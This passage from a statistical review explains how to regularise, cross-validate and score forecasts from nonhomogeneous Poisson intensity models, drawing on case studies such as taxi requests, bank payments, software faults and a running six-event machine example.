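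For the ridge-penalised line fitted to the six events, e is 2 without a penalty, 1.74 at κ = 100 and 1 for a constant rate. The criterion is 23.2 for the unpenalised line, 22.8 at κ = 100, and 22.3 for both κ = 1,000 and a constant rate. It is lowest near κ = 2,500, where the median wait is 1.30 months, but it varies by less than 0.02 from κ = 1,000 upwards. The data therefore favour a strong penalty but don't determine its size. Anyone who uses κ = 100 is relying on reasons other than these data to expect the rate to rise.

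Morgan and colleagues tested their method on simulated arrivals over a 24-hour day, repeating each experiment 500 times. One true curve was six joined straight lines, and the other was a smooth wave with an extra peak. They compared their method with the joined line segments of Zheng and Glynn and a method by Chen and Schmeiser that joins quadratic pieces. The table gives the average area between the fitted and true curves.

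| True curve and days of data | Penalised spline | Quadratic pieces | Linear pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joined lines, 15 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 4.6 |
| Joined lines, 30 | 4.9 | 7.5 | 3.3 |
| Joined lines, 100 | 3.1 | 6.8 | 1.8 |
| Smooth, 15 | 7.8 | 8.8 | 20.9 |
| Smooth, 30 | 5.7 | 6.5 | 16.9 |
| Smooth, 100 | 3.6 | 3.8 | 11.2 |

The linear pieces did best in the first experiment, where they had the true boundaries. Their poor result in the second is partly an artefact, because they had to use boundaries chosen by a routine designed for the quadratic method, often only a handful of them. The comparison between the spline and the quadratic pieces is fairer. Measured by area, the spline's advantage shrinks to 5% at 100 days, but its largest error at any time of day averaged 0.45, compared with 4.0 for the quadratic pieces. The difference in largest error matters to anyone who needs the rate at a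 particular hour.

Morgan and colleagues also fitted 24 summer weeks of arrivals at a hospital emergency department, with a knot every three hours. The counts on Wednesdays, Thursdays and Fridays varied significantly more than Poisson counts would. The spline was still close to the fit from the quadratic method, which doesn't assume a Poisson process, and they conclude that overdispersion does their method little harm. This is reasonable for the curve itself, but the criterion still uses a Poisson likelihood, so in more strongly clustered data it would probably smooth too little and leave some bursts in the curve.

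### Too many bins for the taxis

Regularisation is still needed when the data set is large. In *Learning Generalization and Regularization of Nonhomogeneous Temporal Poisson Processes*, Nguyen Van and Nguyen Xuan (2024) used San Francisco taxi requests, about 14,000 a day. They divided the day into bins, fitted a polynomial in each bin by least squares to 24 days of data, and measured the error on seven other days.

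| Bins | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.54 | 6.30 |
| 7 | 5.23 | 5.23 |
| 11 | 5.10 | 5.07 |
| 14 | 4.91 | 5.21 |
| 26 | 4.76 | 5.24 |
| 48 | 4.38 | 5.31 |
| 79 | 4.26 | 5.48 |

Adding bins necessarily reduced the training error. The test error was lowest with 11 bins and then rose, although 79 bins still did better than three. The same happened with Porto taxi requests, calls to an Israeli bank and a simulated data set, where the best number of bins ranged from 9 to 17.

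The finer bins probably picked up patterns specific to those 24 days, such as a few events that let out at the same hour. Random scatter in the counts is probably not the whole explanation for the 29% gap between the two errors at 79 bins. There were thousands of counts to determine at most a few hundred coefficients, so independent noise would produce a much smaller gap. The test week wasn't harder to predict in general either, since its error was the lower of the two with three bins. If the finer bins did pick up such patterns, data from more days would have helped, but data from more taxis would not.

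To regularise the bins, Nguyen Van and Nguyen Xuan try many random divisions of the day. One version accepts a cut only if the data on both sides pass a test for a Poisson process. The other adds a penalty that grows as bins get shorter. With polynomials in the bins, the first version lowered the test error by 9% to 18% compared with the same number of equal bins, so the gain came from better boundaries, not a simpler curve. A taxi-scheduling program earned 3% to 7% more a day with the new rate estimates.

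### Regularising by adding noise

In the simulations in *Estimation of Poisson arrival processes under linear models*, Moore and Davenport found almost no benefit from a form of regularisation quite different from a ridge or roughness penalty. To remove the dynamic range from their error bound, they added artificial events at a known constant rate β, fitted the combined record, and allowed for β in the likelihood. The theory requires β to equal the highest rate, which in the example would mean mixing some ten or twelve artificial events with the six real ones.

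They also proposed a version without random events, which replaces the artificial ones by their expected contribution:

Σ log(β + λ(tᵢ)) + β ∫ log(β + λ(t)) dt − ∫ λ(t) dt.

Their simulations used 50 bell-shaped basis functions and about 100 events. Adding random events often made the estimates much worse, and more so as β grew. The other version settled at a median error slightly above that of plain maximum likelihood. They report the same behaviour for every basis they tried.

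Expanding the logarithms for large β explains why the error settled. Apart from constants, the criterion approaches

(1/β) × (Σ λ(tᵢ) − ½ ∫ λ(t)² dt),

and maximising this is exactly least squares. So the method moves from maximum likelihood towards another nearly unbiased estimate. It never pulls the curve towards a simpler one. Ridge and roughness penalties reduce error by accepting some bias in return for less scatter, and here there was no bias to trade. The true intensity was also an exact combination of the basis functions, so the simulations didn't test what happens when the model is wrong. Moore and Davenport leave the lasso as an open question.

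### Choosing the strength by random thinning

Forecasters choose the strength of a penalty with an information criterion or by cross-validation, in which they fit the curve to part of the data and score it on the rest. Sancetta prefers a criterion that counts the nonzero coefficients because it takes less computing, but adds that with very large samples this criterion selects very large models, while cross-validation with a large validation set tends to select smaller ones.

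A single record of events is harder to split into training and validation sets than a list of patients. Cronie, Moradi and Biscio (2021), in *Statistical learning and cross-validation for point processes*, recommend random thinning. Each event goes into the training set with probability p and into the validation set otherwise, independently of the rest. If the events follow a Poisson process, the two sets are independent Poisson processes with intensities pλ(t) and (1 − p)λ(t). The forecaster fits the model to the training set, multiplies the fitted intensity by (1 − p)/p and computes its log-likelihood on the validation set. After many random splits, the forecaster chooses the penalty with the best average score. Neufeld, Dharamshi and colleagues (2023), in *Data thinning for convolution-closed distributions*, apply the same idea to counts, splitting one Poisson count into independent parts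 that add up to it.

The more familiar cross-validation schemes divide the events into folds of fixed size or leave out one event at a time. *Comparison of Point Process Learning and its special case Takacs-Fiksel estimation* (2024) explains that these schemes thin the events dependently, which makes them mathematically intractable for point processes. The thinning is dependent because the set sizes are fixed, so assigning one event to a set leaves one fewer place in it for the others.

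Martinez Herrera and Cheysson (2026) tested thinning on self-exciting processes in *Ridge-penalised spectral least-squares estimation for point processes*. They simulated 256 records at each of four lengths, averaging about 100 events in the shortest and 800 in the longest. For every record they tried 18 penalty strengths and values of p from 0.3 to 0.8, with ten random splits each. Ridge reduced the error substantially in the short records, mainly by stabilising the estimate of how fast the excitation fades, but it did not help significantly in the long ones. At every length, the procedure selected the smallest penalty, which was practically zero, about half the time.

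In short records the best p was usually 0.8, because the fit needed most of the events. With more data, the best p fell to 0.5. Six events are too few for any p, because p = 0.8 would leave the validation set empty in 26% of splits and p = 0.5 would leave an average of only three events for training.

Thinning is also harder to use with self-exciting processes than with Poisson processes, because deleting events at random leaves a process whose rate, given the remaining events, is hard to compute. This rules out maximum likelihood on the thinned data, so Martinez Herrera and Cheysson fitted the frequency spectrum instead. For maximum likelihood, they left out one quarter of the time window at a time and joined the remaining parts. Their thinning method beat the other spectral methods, but maximum likelihood had lower errors than any of them at every record length.

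The main problem with thinning for forecasting is that the training and validation events come from the same period. A good validation score shows that the curve interpolates well within months 0 to 12, but it is little evidence of how well the curve predicts month 13. Curves that nearly coincide within those 12 months get almost the same score, even if they are far apart a year later.

Thinning can even favour a curve that follows noise. Suppose events come in pairs, minutes apart, at unpredictable times. With p = 0.5, half of the pairs have one event in each set, so a curve with a narrow spike at every training event predicts the validation events well. The selected penalty would be far too weak, and the spikes would be useless after the forecast origin. Leaving out blocks of time prevents this mistake, but only the last block has no training data after it, so this still mostly tests interpolation.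 To test a forecast, the validation events must come after all the events used in the fit.

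## Forecasting beyond the data and scoring the result

With a single record, a forecaster can test a forecast only by holding back the later events. For example, the forecaster cuts the record off at month 6, fits a curve to the events so far, forecasts the next one and compares the forecast with what happened. The forecaster then moves the cutoff, called the forecast origin, forward and repeats the process. At each origin, the forecaster must make every choice again, including the degree of the polynomial and the strength of any penalty, because a degree chosen from the full record depends partly on the events it is supposed to predict.

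Even then, someone who has seen the whole record may still be influenced by it. Earthquake forecasting has a stricter rule. Its testing centres score a model only on earthquakes recorded after the model was submitted, as Brehmer, Gneiting and colleagues (2021) describe in *Using scoring functions to evaluate point process forecasts*.

### Scoring an arrival time

The usual score for a forecast of an arrival time is the logarithmic score, minus the logarithm of the density that the forecast gave to the actual wait. For a wait w from origin t, it is

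−log f(w) = Λ(t+w) − Λ(t) − log λ(t+w),

and lower is better. This is the event's contribution to the log-likelihood with the sign reversed. The difference from fitting is that the coefficients were fixed before the event happened.

Rewarding the density itself, without the logarithm, encourages dishonest forecasts. Suppose the true rate is 1 a month and a forecaster announces a constant rate r. The expected density at the actual wait is r/(1+r), which keeps increasing with r, so the forecaster does best by announcing that the event is about to happen. The expected log score is r − log r, which is lowest, and so best, at the true rate, r = 1. Statisticians call a score strictly proper if only the true distribution gets the best expected score, as is the case with the log score.

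*Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) shows the problem in a simulation of 10,000 products that fail after three stages of wear. Two forecasters know how long the first two stages lasted, but one uses the correct rate for the last stage and the other uses double that rate. The forecaster with the doubled rate gets the higher average density, 0.67 against 0.50. The log score, where lower is better, ranks the correct forecaster first, 0.99 against 1.29.

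*Validation of point process predictions with proper scoring rules* (2021) recommends the log score whenever it is available, particularly when all the competing models are Poisson, because tests based on it tend to detect real differences better. However, if an event happens when the forecast rate is zero, the score is infinite, no matter how good the other forecasts were.

The table shows scores for forecasts of the next event from three origins in the six-event running example. At each origin, the three curves are fitted by maximum likelihood to all the events so far, with the rate kept nonnegative up to the origin.

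| Forecast origin | Next event | Constant rate | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 6 | Month 7 | 1.43 | 1.03 | 1.91 |
| Month 8 | Month 9 | 1.36 | 1.04 | 1.60 |
| Month 10 | Month 11.5 | 1.44 | 1.44 | 1.52 |
| Total | | 4.23 | 3.52 | 5.03 |

The quadratic does worse than the constant rate, although it had the highest likelihood of the three at every origin. After the events at months 2 and 5, the best-fitting quadratic is t(8 − t)/36, which peaks at month 4 and falls to zero at month 8. If the next event had come a little after month 8 instead of at month 7, the score would have been infinite. The quadratic fitted at month 8 also bends downwards and reaches zero at month 10.8. The quadratic fitted at month 10, after two more events, bends upwards.

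The line scores better than the constant rate by about 0.7 in total, and nearly all of that comes from the first two forecasts. The average difference is 0.24 with a standard error of 0.12, so it is about 2 standard errors from zero. With only three forecasts, it would have to be 4.3 standard errors from zero to be significant at the 5% level, so the result favours the line but is not conclusive.

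The total is a fair summary here because the number of forecasts was fixed in advance. When a test covers a fixed stretch of time and scores every event in it, Brehmer and colleagues warn against dividing the total by the number of events, because the model has to forecast that number too. If the true expected number is 6 and the score is divided by the actual number, a constant-rate forecaster does best by announcing 4.8. The time between the last event and the end of the test also needs a score. With that included, the total log score equals minus the log-likelihood of the test period.

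### How much of the past to use

The forecasts in the table use an expanding window, which keeps all the data since month 0. A rolling window keeps only the most recent data, so it can follow a rate that changes in ways the model does not describe, but it leaves fewer events to fit the model to.

The compromise can be worked out for a constant rate fitted to a rising trend. Suppose the true rate has slope b and has reached λ₀ at the origin. The average rate over the last L months is too low by bL/2, because it describes the middle of the window, and its variance is λ₀/L − b/2. The expected squared error is therefore

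b²L²/4 + λ₀/L − b/2,

which is smallest when L³ = 2λ₀/b². For the hand-drawn line at month 12, with λ₀ = 0.8 and b = 0.05, the best window is 8.6 months long and its typical error is 0.34 events a month. Windows of 6 and 12 months both have a typical error of 0.36, so the choice hardly matters. The formula also needs the slope, and a forecaster who knew the slope would not be using a constant rate.

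In the example, a rolling six-month average scores 4.27 over the three forecasts, almost the same as the 4.23 of the expanding average. Their forecasts at month 12 are quite different, however. The last six months contain four events, which gives a rate of 0.67 per month and a median wait of 1.04 months, compared with 1.39 months from the full record. If several window lengths are tried on a short record, the best score is mostly due to luck.

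A constant rate belongs in every test as the baseline, whatever the window. It has only one coefficient to estimate, and a more elaborate curve that can't forecast later events better than the constant rate is adding more noise than information.

### Events that have not happened yet

Some forecasts have to be scored before the event has happened. Leaving those cases out unfairly favors forecasters who predict short waits, because only the cases with short waits remain. In the simulation by Taggart and colleagues, about 21% of the products had failed after four months. Scoring only those products ranked the pessimistic forecaster above the correct one, even under a score that is strictly proper when all the failure times are available.

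The remedy is to fix a horizon h in advance and score what happened up to it. If the event comes within the horizon, the score is the usual −log f(w). If it doesn't, the score is minus the logarithm of the probability of no event, which for a Poisson forecast is simply

Λ(t+h) − Λ(t),

the number of events that the forecaster expected. Suppose month 13 of the example passes without an event. The constant rate then scores 0.50 and the line fitted to the full record scores 0.90. One quiet month would cancel more than half of the line's lead.

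Such cases can easily be the majority. Taggart and colleagues at the Australian Bureau of Meteorology examined 665 rounds of river forecasts, each covering the next seven days. In over 81% of cases, the river did not reach even the minor flood level in that time.

A forecast of the median wait, or of any other quantile, can still be scored. The forecaster replaces any forecast or outcome beyond the horizon with the horizon itself, then applies the usual loss for that quantile, which for the median is the absolute error. Taggart and colleagues prove that no score of this kind works for the mean. Two forecasts can give the same probabilities for every date up to the horizon and still have different means, so data collected by then can't distinguish them.

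Even when no events are missing, the error measure also has to match the number used to summarize the forecast. Expected absolute error is lowest when that number is the median. When Taggart and colleagues used absolute error to score forecasts of the mean, the pessimist won again, with an average error of 0.71 months against 0.73 for the correct forecaster. When the same forecasters reported medians, the correct one won.

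### Checking calibration

Scores rank forecasts, but even the best-scoring forecast may be poor. The cumulative intensity Λ provides a way to check. If the intensities are right, the increases Λ(t+w) − Λ(t) over non-overlapping waits are independent exponential draws with mean 1.

From the three origins of the example, the constant rate gives readings of 0.33, 0.38 and 0.75, and the line gives 0.63, 0.64 and 1.52. The constant rate's average of 0.49 means that events came about twice as soon as expected under that rate. This is only weak evidence against the constant rate, because three exponential draws have an average that low 18% of the time. With a longer test, a forecaster can compare the whole distribution of readings with the exponential curve and check that low readings don't tend to follow one another. If a wait outlasts the horizon, its reading is only a lower limit and has to be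 scored that way.

Many analysts run this check on the events they used for the fit, which makes it much weaker. When a line is fitted by maximum likelihood, the expected number of events equals the observed number, n. The rescaled gaps, including the unfinished one at the end, therefore add up to n, and their average is close to 1, whatever the shape of the true intensity.

Baars, Can and Laeven (2025) explain in *Asymptotically distribution-free goodness-of-fit testing for point processes* that fitted coefficients usually match the data better than the true ones would. A test that treats them as the truth therefore rejects too seldom, and a model may pass only because the test is too lenient. Their corrected test makes the standard ETAS model of aftershocks look less adequate on real earthquake data than the usual tests do, and it rejects a model of Rocky Mountain spotted fever in Florida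 that the usual tests accept. Their theory assumes a process whose statistical behaviour does not change over time, which excludes a polynomial trend, but using fitted coefficients creates the same problem in models with trends.

Testing on new data does not fully solve the problem. *Hawkes Processes with Variable Length Memory* (2025) explains that testing on the fitting data tends to overstate the p-value, the probability that a correct model would produce a mismatch at least as large, while testing on an independent sample tends to understate it. On new data, errors in the estimated coefficients add to the mismatch, so even a model of the right form can fail. This is reasonable when judging a forecast, since a badly estimated rate gives a bad forecast, but misleading when checking whether the intensity really is a straight line. One way to account for estimation error is to use a bootstrap,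 which simulates many records from the fitted model and refits the model to each to find how large a mismatch is normal. *On goodness-of-fit testing for self-exciting point processes* (2024) develops a bootstrap test for processes in which events trigger further events.

### Payments to foreign banks

*Adaptive Financial Fraud Detection in Imbalanced Data with Time-Varying Poisson Processes* (Houssou, Bovay and Robert) tests constant, linear and quadratic intensities on later data. The dataset contains about 18 million transactions made over two years at a financial institution. The transactions had no fraud labels, so the study counts every payment to a bank outside Switzerland as fraud. The results therefore show how well the models predict foreign payments, which may have little to do with how well they would predict actual fraud.

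Houssou, Bovay and Robert sorted clients by the share of their payments that went abroad and drew 500 clients at random from each of four groups. For each client, they fitted the intensities to the first 80% of transactions and tested them on the last 20%. They restricted the coefficients to prevent negative rates. The fixed versions keep the same coefficients throughout the test, while the re-estimated versions use a rolling window that moves forward one transaction at a time.

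The main measure is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen foreign payment gets a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen domestic one from the same client. Random guessing gives 0.5. The table shows the average over clients.

| Share of payments abroad | Constant, fixed | Line, fixed | Quadratic, fixed | Constant, re-estimated | Line, re-estimated | Quadratic, re-estimated |
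|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 0.675 | 0.684 | 0.677 | 0.503 | 0.500 | 0.472 |
| 1% to 5% | 0.717 | 0.733 | 0.727 | 0.658 | 0.639 | 0.613 |
| 5% to 10% | 0.710 | 0.717 | 0.714 | 0.683 | 0.671 | 0.650 |
| 10% to 20% | 0.695 | 0.709 | 0.709 | 0.675 | 0.655 | 0.651 |

Houssou, Bovay and Robert call the fixed line the best model. In the group with the fewest foreign payments, its average AUC is 0.010 higher than the constant rate's, but the AUC varies between clients with a standard deviation of about 0.23. With 500 clients, each average has a standard error of about 0.01, as large as the difference between the models. A comparison client by client could be more precise, because all the models were tested on the same clients, but they don't report one.

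There is still some evidence for the line. It beats the constant rate in all four groups, which would happen by luck one time in 16. The study's other measure, average precision, depends more on whether the payments with the highest predicted probabilities are foreign. The line leads on that measure by 0.390 to 0.333 in the first group and by 0.567 to 0.512 in the second, both a little over two standard errors even if we ignore the pairing. The quadratic never beats the line on either measure, so there seems to be a small advantage in letting the rate slope and none in letting it curve as well.

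The poor results of the re-estimated models are weaker evidence against rolling windows than they appear, because the study sets the rate to zero for any client with no foreign payments in the window. In the study's example, a client makes six domestic payments in the training data, then one foreign and two domestic payments in the test data. The fixed model gives all three test payments a probability of zero, for an AUC of 0.5. The re-estimated model also gives the foreign payment zero, but it is then updated with that payment and gives the two domestic ones positive probabilities, for an AUC of 0. This should happen most often to clients with few foreign payments, and re-estimation does worst for those clients. For the constant rate, the loss from re-estimating shrinks from 0.17 in the first group to 0.02 in the last. Houssou, Bovay and Robert name the zero rule and the window length as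 possible causes, and suggest trying other lengths or a stochastic intensity.

A more basic problem is the predicted probability itself. For a transaction at time u, when the last observation was at time t, the study uses

1 − exp(−[Λ(u) − Λ(t)]).

This is the probability of at least one foreign payment between t and u, not the probability that the transaction at u is foreign. For a client who makes ten payments a month, one in a hundred of them abroad, the foreign rate is 0.1 a month. After a year without payments, the formula gives the next payment a 70% chance of being foreign. If foreign and domestic payments arrive as independent Poisson processes, the correct probability is the foreign rate divided by the total rate at that moment, which is still 1%. The formula also gives a very low probability to a transaction that follows another within minutes, so it would miss a rapid series of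 frauds, as Houssou, Bovay and Robert acknowledge.

With constant rates, the correct answer is thus the client's usual share of foreign payments, which is the study's naive baseline. The baseline gives every payment the same probability and can't rank them, so its AUC is 0.5. The constant-rate model ranks payments by the time elapsed, and because an AUC depends only on the ranking, any positive rate would have given the same result. The model's success presumably means that foreign payments tended to follow longer pauses. This pattern may be useful to a bank, but independent constant-rate processes wouldn't produce it. The AUC also doesn't show that the estimated intensity was accurate, which a log score would have tested.

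### Eleven curves for software faults

Okamura (2026), in *A Note on Kernel Regression with Several Bandwidth Selection Methods*, compared classical Poisson models with a kernel method for forecasting software faults. For the classical forecasts, Okamura fitted 11 models to each data set and kept the one with the lowest Akaike information criterion, which is −2ℓ plus twice the number of coefficients. The kernel method assumes no formula for the intensity. It estimates the intensity by spreading each past event over a short stretch of time, then predicts future faults step by step by regression. The tests used three classic records of fault times and three sets of GitHub bug reports, with forecasts for each from an early, a middle and a final phase of testing.

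The kernel method had the smaller average error in 8 of the 18 comparisons. A fair coin would come up heads eight times or fewer in 18 tosses about 41% of the time, and the comparisons are not independent, since each data set supplies three. So there is no sign that either approach is better overall. This is still useful to a forecaster with a favourite curve, because even choosing among 11 parametric shapes, using a criterion that penalises extra coefficients, gave no clear advantage over a method without a formula.

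### Forecasting from similar sequences

Goulding, Preston and Smith (2016), in *Event series prediction via non-homogeneous Poisson process modelling*, forecast from earlier sequences of the same kind, such as a hospital's arrivals on previous days, instead of extending a curve past its data. Their method needs many such sequences. To forecast what follows 3 p.m. today, it uses what followed 3 p.m. on similar days.

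The method assumes that each sequence came from one of a small number of Poisson processes, each with its own intensity. It fits them in alternating steps:

1. Given the current intensities, calculate the probability that each past sequence came from each process.
2. Given those probabilities, refit the intensities by maximum likelihood, so that a sequence counts most towards the process it probably came from.
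3. Repeat until the intensities settle.

Each intensity is a weighted sum of 120 bell-shaped curves spread over the period. The method assigns a new sequence to the process under which its events so far are most likely, then forecasts the next event using that process's median wait.

Goulding and colleagues tested this on daily arrivals of patients with four kinds of complaint at five busy British emergency departments, and on the shopping trips of 500 households over three months. In each of 50 repetitions on the hospital data, they drew 400 sequences at random, trained on 80% of them, cut off each remaining sequence at a random point, and forecast its next event. They tested the household data the same way. The table gives the average absolute errors.

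| Forecast of the next event | Patients (hours) | Shopping trips (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap in the sequence's own history | 4.3 | 1.91 |
| Mean gap over all training sequences | 3.7 | 1.90 |
| Decision tree of piecewise-constant rates | 3.0 | 1.76 |
| Mean wait in the most similar sequences | 3.0 | 1.52 |
| Similar sequences, Poisson median | 2.8 | 1.52 |

On the hospital data, the method beat the next-best methods by about 12 minutes, a statistically significant difference. On the shopping data, it matched a simpler method that averages the waits in the four most similar sequences. Both methods use data from similar sequences, and they improved on forecasts based on a household's own average gap by about a fifth.

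Part of the method's lead over the averages comes from the error measure, because absolute error favours medians and three of the competing methods forecast means. For exponential waits, forecasting the mean instead of the median raises the error by 6%, much less than the gap of about a third between the method and a hospital sequence's own mean. The random split is a more serious limitation. Training days could come after the day being forecast, so the test does not measure how well last year's patterns would predict this year's events.

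Goulding and colleagues point out that the method also cannot forecast past the end of the longest earlier sequence, because there are no data beyond that point. The owner of the machine in the running example has only one record and none from similar machines. With records from twenty similar machines that had already passed their thirteenth month in service, the owner could estimate the rate in month 13 directly and would have little need for a polynomial.

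### Degree and horizon

In these tests, a linear trend sometimes improves the forecast, but the results don't yet justify adding a quadratic term. On the fraud data, the linear model does slightly better than both the constant and the quadratic, and the top of the ranking is the same for the three forecasts in the running example. Glynn and Zheng's week-ahead forecasts of product sales are stronger evidence for a linear trend, but only for products with a clear trend. Okamura's result is a reason not to expect much from a more sophisticated formula.

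All of these forecasts, apart perhaps from the software ones, look only a short way ahead, and the case against higher degrees becomes much stronger with distance. The error formula for least squares can be extended past the end of the data. If the true rate is constant and the record contains n events on average, the typical error of the fitted rate, as a share of the true one, is the square root of

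(1/n) × Σ (2j + 1) Pⱼ(u)²,

where the sum runs over the Legendre polynomials in the fit and u = 2t/T − 1 is now greater than 1. For six events in twelve months:

| Fitted curve | Month 12 | Month 13 | Month 18 | Month 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 41% | 41% | 41% | 41% |
| Line | 82% | 92% | 147% | 216% |
| Quadratic | 122% | 168% | 523% | 1,206% |

A linear fit would need 52 events in the first twelve months to bring the error at month 18 down to 50%, and a quadratic fit would need 657. These figures account only for the scatter in the coefficients. They hold only if the rate keeps following the fitted form after month 12, which no amount of earlier data can guarantee. Likewise, the 41% figure for the constant rate holds only if there is no trend.

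The best model at one horizon may not be the best at another, so the test should use the horizon that matters for the decision. One forecaster in Taggart and colleagues' simulation knew how long two of the three stages of wear had lasted but assumed a last stage three times too long. Another knew only how long the first stage had lasted but made no mistakes. On a score that compares forecast probabilities with outcomes at every date up to the horizon, the first forecaster did better than the second at six months but worse at twelve.

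Longer horizons also leave fewer tests. If the first fit needs at least six months of data, a twelve-month record allows six separate forecasts one month ahead, or one forecast six months ahead, but none a year ahead. The machine's owner can therefore partly check a forecast for month 13, but has to judge any forecast for month 24 by what is known about the machine.

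## Intensities that are themselves random

Most of the forecasts so far have been plug-in forecasts, which treat the fitted coefficients as if they were the true ones. Six events leave even a constant rate uncertain by about 40%, so a plug-in forecast looks more certain than it should. In some processes, chance also affects the intensity itself, and not just the forecaster's knowledge of it. Four situations are easy to confuse:

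- The machine has a fixed intensity, but the forecaster doesn't know its coefficients exactly.
- In a mixed Poisson process, chance sets each machine's rate once, perhaps through a flaw in manufacture, and the rate then stays the same.
- In a Cox process, the rate keeps changing at random for reasons that the record doesn't include, such as how hard the operators run the machine.
- In a self-exciting process, also called a Hawkes process, each event raises the rate for a while, as when one breakdown strains other parts.

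An intensity can also depend on measured conditions, such as the weather. It is then random unless those conditions are known, in which case it is a fixed function of time.

### Averaging over an uncertain rate

Suppose the forecaster has several candidate intensities and a probability for each. The chance of waiting longer than s is the average of the chances under the candidates,

P(W > s) = E[e^(−Λ)],

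where Λ is the expected number of events in the next s months and differs from one candidate to another. This gives a predictive distribution. A plug-in forecast with the same average intensity uses e^(−E[Λ]) instead, which is never larger, because the curve e^(−x) bends upwards.

For example, suppose the rate is either 0.25 or 0.75 events a month, with equal probability. Over four months, Λ is 1 or 3, and the chance of no event is 37% or 5%, which averages to 21%. Plugging in the average rate of 0.5 gives 13.5%. Long waits come mostly from the slow rate, so averaging the rates first makes the forecast underestimate the chance of a long wait.

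For a constant rate and the six events, the likelihood is proportional to λ⁶e^(−12λ). If the prior (the distribution for λ before seeing the record) is proportional to 1/λ, the result is a gamma distribution with shape 6 and rate parameter 12, whose density is proportional to λ⁵e^(−12λ). Its mean is 6/12 = 0.5, the same as the plug-in rate, but it gives a 90% chance that λ is anywhere between 0.22 and 0.88. Averaging e^(−λs) over it gives

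P(W > s) = (1 + s/12)^(−6).

The median wait is 12(2^(1/6) − 1), or 1.47 months, compared with 1.39 for the plug-in forecast. The difference is much larger for long waits. The 95% point is 7.8 months instead of 6.0, and a year without an event has a probability of 1.6% instead of 0.25%. Ten years of data at the same average rate would bring the 95% point down to 6.1 months.

Uncertainty matters more for a line, because six events determine its slope so poorly. With the same prior for the average rate, and with every slope equally likely between the steepest falling and steepest rising lines that stay nonnegative over the twelve months, there is a 78% chance, given the record, that the rate is rising. Averaging over all the lines, and keeping a falling line at zero once it gets there, gives a median wait of 1.11 months and a 90% point of 5.3 months, compared with plug-in values of 0.78 and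 2.4 months for the line fitted by maximum likelihood. The averaged forecast also gives a 5% chance that no further event ever happens, which the plug-in forecast rules out. These differences arise partly from the upward bend of e^(−x) and partly because the average line has about half the slope of the best-fitting one.

### Laplace's rule in continuous time

Laplace's rule of succession is an older way to allow for an uncertain rate. After S successes in T trials, it puts the chance of success in the next trial at (S + 1)/(T + 2). In *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Epoch AI, 2022), Sevilla and Erdil point out that the answer depends on how long a trial lasts. After a decade without an earthquake, the chance of another such decade is 2/3 if each trial lasts a decade, but 11/21 (52%) if each lasts a year. For the six events, monthly trials give a 50% chance of an event in month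 13, and daily trials give about 43%.

To remove this dependence, Sevilla and Erdil use the prior 1/λ, which stays the same when the unit of time changes. The chance of no event during a further time t is then (1 + t/T)^(−S), the same formula as in the gamma example. When S is zero, this formula gives a 100% chance of no event over any period, so they add one virtual event. For consistency, they recommend adding it for every S, which changes the exponent to −(S + 1). If the window starts at the first recorded event, Sevilla and Erdil subtract one event, because the first event was certain to be in the window and so carries no information about the rate.

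The example has a fixed window, so their recommended exponent is 7.

| Forecast from month 12 | Plug-in rate of 0.5 | Gamma, exponent 6 | Laplace's rule, exponent 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median wait (months) | 1.39 | 1.47 | 1.25 |
| Mean wait (months) | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| 95% point (months) | 6.0 | 7.8 | 6.4 |
| Chance of no event for a year | 0.25% | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The virtual event raises the average rate to 7/12, or 0.58 a month, so the median wait is shorter than in the plug-in forecast. The 95% point is still later because the rate is uncertain.

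The argument from units does not decide between the exponents S and S + 1, because a change of units only multiplies a prior proportional to any power of λ by a constant, which cancels out of the forecast. The flat prior is one of these priors, and it gives S + 1. A separate argument supports S when the record ends at the Sth event rather than on a date chosen in advance. If T is the time up to that event, the formula with exponent S gives the correct long-run frequency of waits whatever the true rate is. Neither exponent has this exact guarantee for a fixed window.

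The choice matters when there are few events. Sevilla and Erdil use the three earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more in Chile between 2010 and 2015 to forecast the chance of no such earthquake from mid-2022 to the start of 2030. The 1/λ prior gives 37.8%, while Laplace's rule with monthly trials gives 24%. Adding the virtual event to the 1/λ calculation would give 23%, so that one event accounts for almost all of the difference. With the 14 earthquakes since 1906, the gap is smaller, as the 1/λ prior gives 44.4% and Laplace's rule with yearly trials gives 39.5%.

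Sevilla and Erdil warn that the virtual event makes the rule unreliable when there are good reasons to expect a long wait, and that the rule is unsuitable for forecasting much further ahead than the record goes back. The rule also assumes a constant rate, so it ignores any trend in the six events.

### A rate that chance sets once

In a mixed Poisson process, the distribution of rates describes a population. Some machines in a factory are sturdier than others, and each keeps its own rate. Chiu, Jackson and Kreinin (2020), in *Backward Simulation of Multivariate Mixed Poisson Processes*, give the mean and variance of the count over a time t. If the rates have mean m and variance v, these are

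mt and mt + vt².

If the rates average 0.5 a month with a standard deviation of 0.2, the counts over a year have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 3.4, compared with 2.4 for a Poisson process. If the rates follow a gamma distribution, the counts follow a negative binomial distribution, a common choice for overdispersed counts.

For a single machine, the next-event formula for a random rate is the same as for uncertain coefficients. Chiu and colleagues remark that the distribution of rates can serve as a prior. They prove that, given the number of events in a window, the dates are independent and uniform over it, whatever the distribution of rates. The dates from one machine therefore provide no evidence that its rate came from a distribution. Counts from many machines do provide such evidence, because they show how much the rates differ.

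Data from those other machines can change the forecast a good deal. Suppose the breakdown rates of machines in a large factory have a mean of 0.25 a month and a standard deviation of 0.125. A gamma distribution with shape 4 and rate parameter 16 has this mean and standard deviation. Six events in twelve months raise the parameters to 10 and 28, so the estimated rate for this machine is 0.36 a month and the median wait is 2.0 months. The machine has broken down twice as often as the average one, but the forecaster attributes part of the difference to bad luck.

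The intensity can also vary over time. Khribi (2017), in *Prediction problems using maximum entropy models*, gives each unit the intensity αf(t), where every unit has the same curve f and chance sets the multiplier α once for each unit. If F is the integral of f from time 0 and α has a gamma distribution with shape k and rate parameter c, then after n events by time t

P(W > s) = [(c + F(t)) / (c + F(t+s))]^(k+n).

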